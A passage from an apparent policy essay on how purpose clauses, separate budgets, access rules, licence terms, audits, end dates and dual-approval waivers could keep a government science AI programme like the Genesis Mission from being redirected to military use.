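| Separate budget | The legislature, or officials with power to move money | Mixed: Congress moved BioShield money, but both chambers refused to move hydrogen money to AI |
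| Access rules | Whoever runs the computers and data | Useful for privacy and security, but they seldom limit the purpose |
| Licence terms | The model's owner | Poor, especially once the weights are public |
| Outside audit | Whoever commissions it or can ignore its advice | Good at finding problems, weaker at getting them fixed |
| End date | Whoever can renew the programme | The Exascale Computing Project ended when planned, but lost key staff |

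A purpose clause gives little protection if it is easy to change. The Genesis order has no end date. Under its terms, nobody gains a right they can enforce in court, so a scientist who thought the mission had strayed from its purpose could not use the order to sue. The purpose clause of a restricted programme should list the permitted kinds of data and omit phrases like "emerging national needs".

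Separate budgets help because they force someone to ask openly for a transfer. They work best when the legislature gives the restricted programme its own budget line and forbids officials to move money out of it. The separation has to cover staff and computing time too, or a security project can use the civilian programme's resources without taking its money.

The Genesis order requires strict vetting of users and has rules on privacy and classified data, which determine who may use the platform and under what conditions. But a vetted researcher with permission to use veterans' records can still train a model on them. Access rules can keep the programme to science only if they also cover the purpose of the work and the dataset.

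Owners can waive licence terms at any time, and users can ignore them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Within days, Meta said it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use the models. A public owner would face the same pressure to waive its terms, so a government that wants them to last should keep the weights private and give an independent body the right to grant exceptions.

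The executive order behind the Genesis Mission requires the Department of Energy to report to the president every year on the programme's platform, users, results and partnerships. The department is reporting on its own programme, and the order doesn't require it to say whether projects have stayed within the original fields. GAO, the US federal auditor, has found weak management of government supercomputing, but the department rejected some of its recommendations. An auditor of a restricted model needs stronger powers, such as the right to withhold the next payment until the programme removes unapproved data.

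An end date means someone has to defend the programme's current purpose before it gets more money. But the programme's bargaining position is also weakest then, and a defence ministry offering to pay for renewal could ask for almost anything. The funder should therefore decide on renewal at least a year before the end date and set aside enough money to maintain the model if it doesn't renew.

Even if a waiver is unlikely in any one year, it becomes likely over a long period. If whoever controls a rule has a 5 percent chance of waiving it each year, the chance that the rule survives 20 years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 percent. If a waiver needs the agreement of two independent bodies, each with a 5 percent chance of agreeing in a given year, the yearly risk falls to 0.25 percent and the rule's chance of surviving 20 years rises to 95 percent. Real bodies aren't fully independent, because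 a war or a spending crisis would influence both, so the rule's true chance of survival would be lower than 95 percent.

The second body should gain nothing from a waiver. A defence ministry and a laboratory seeking its funding would be a poor pair, because both would benefit from approving one. A legislature and an independent science academy would be better. They could also publish each request before deciding on it, to give scientists time to object.
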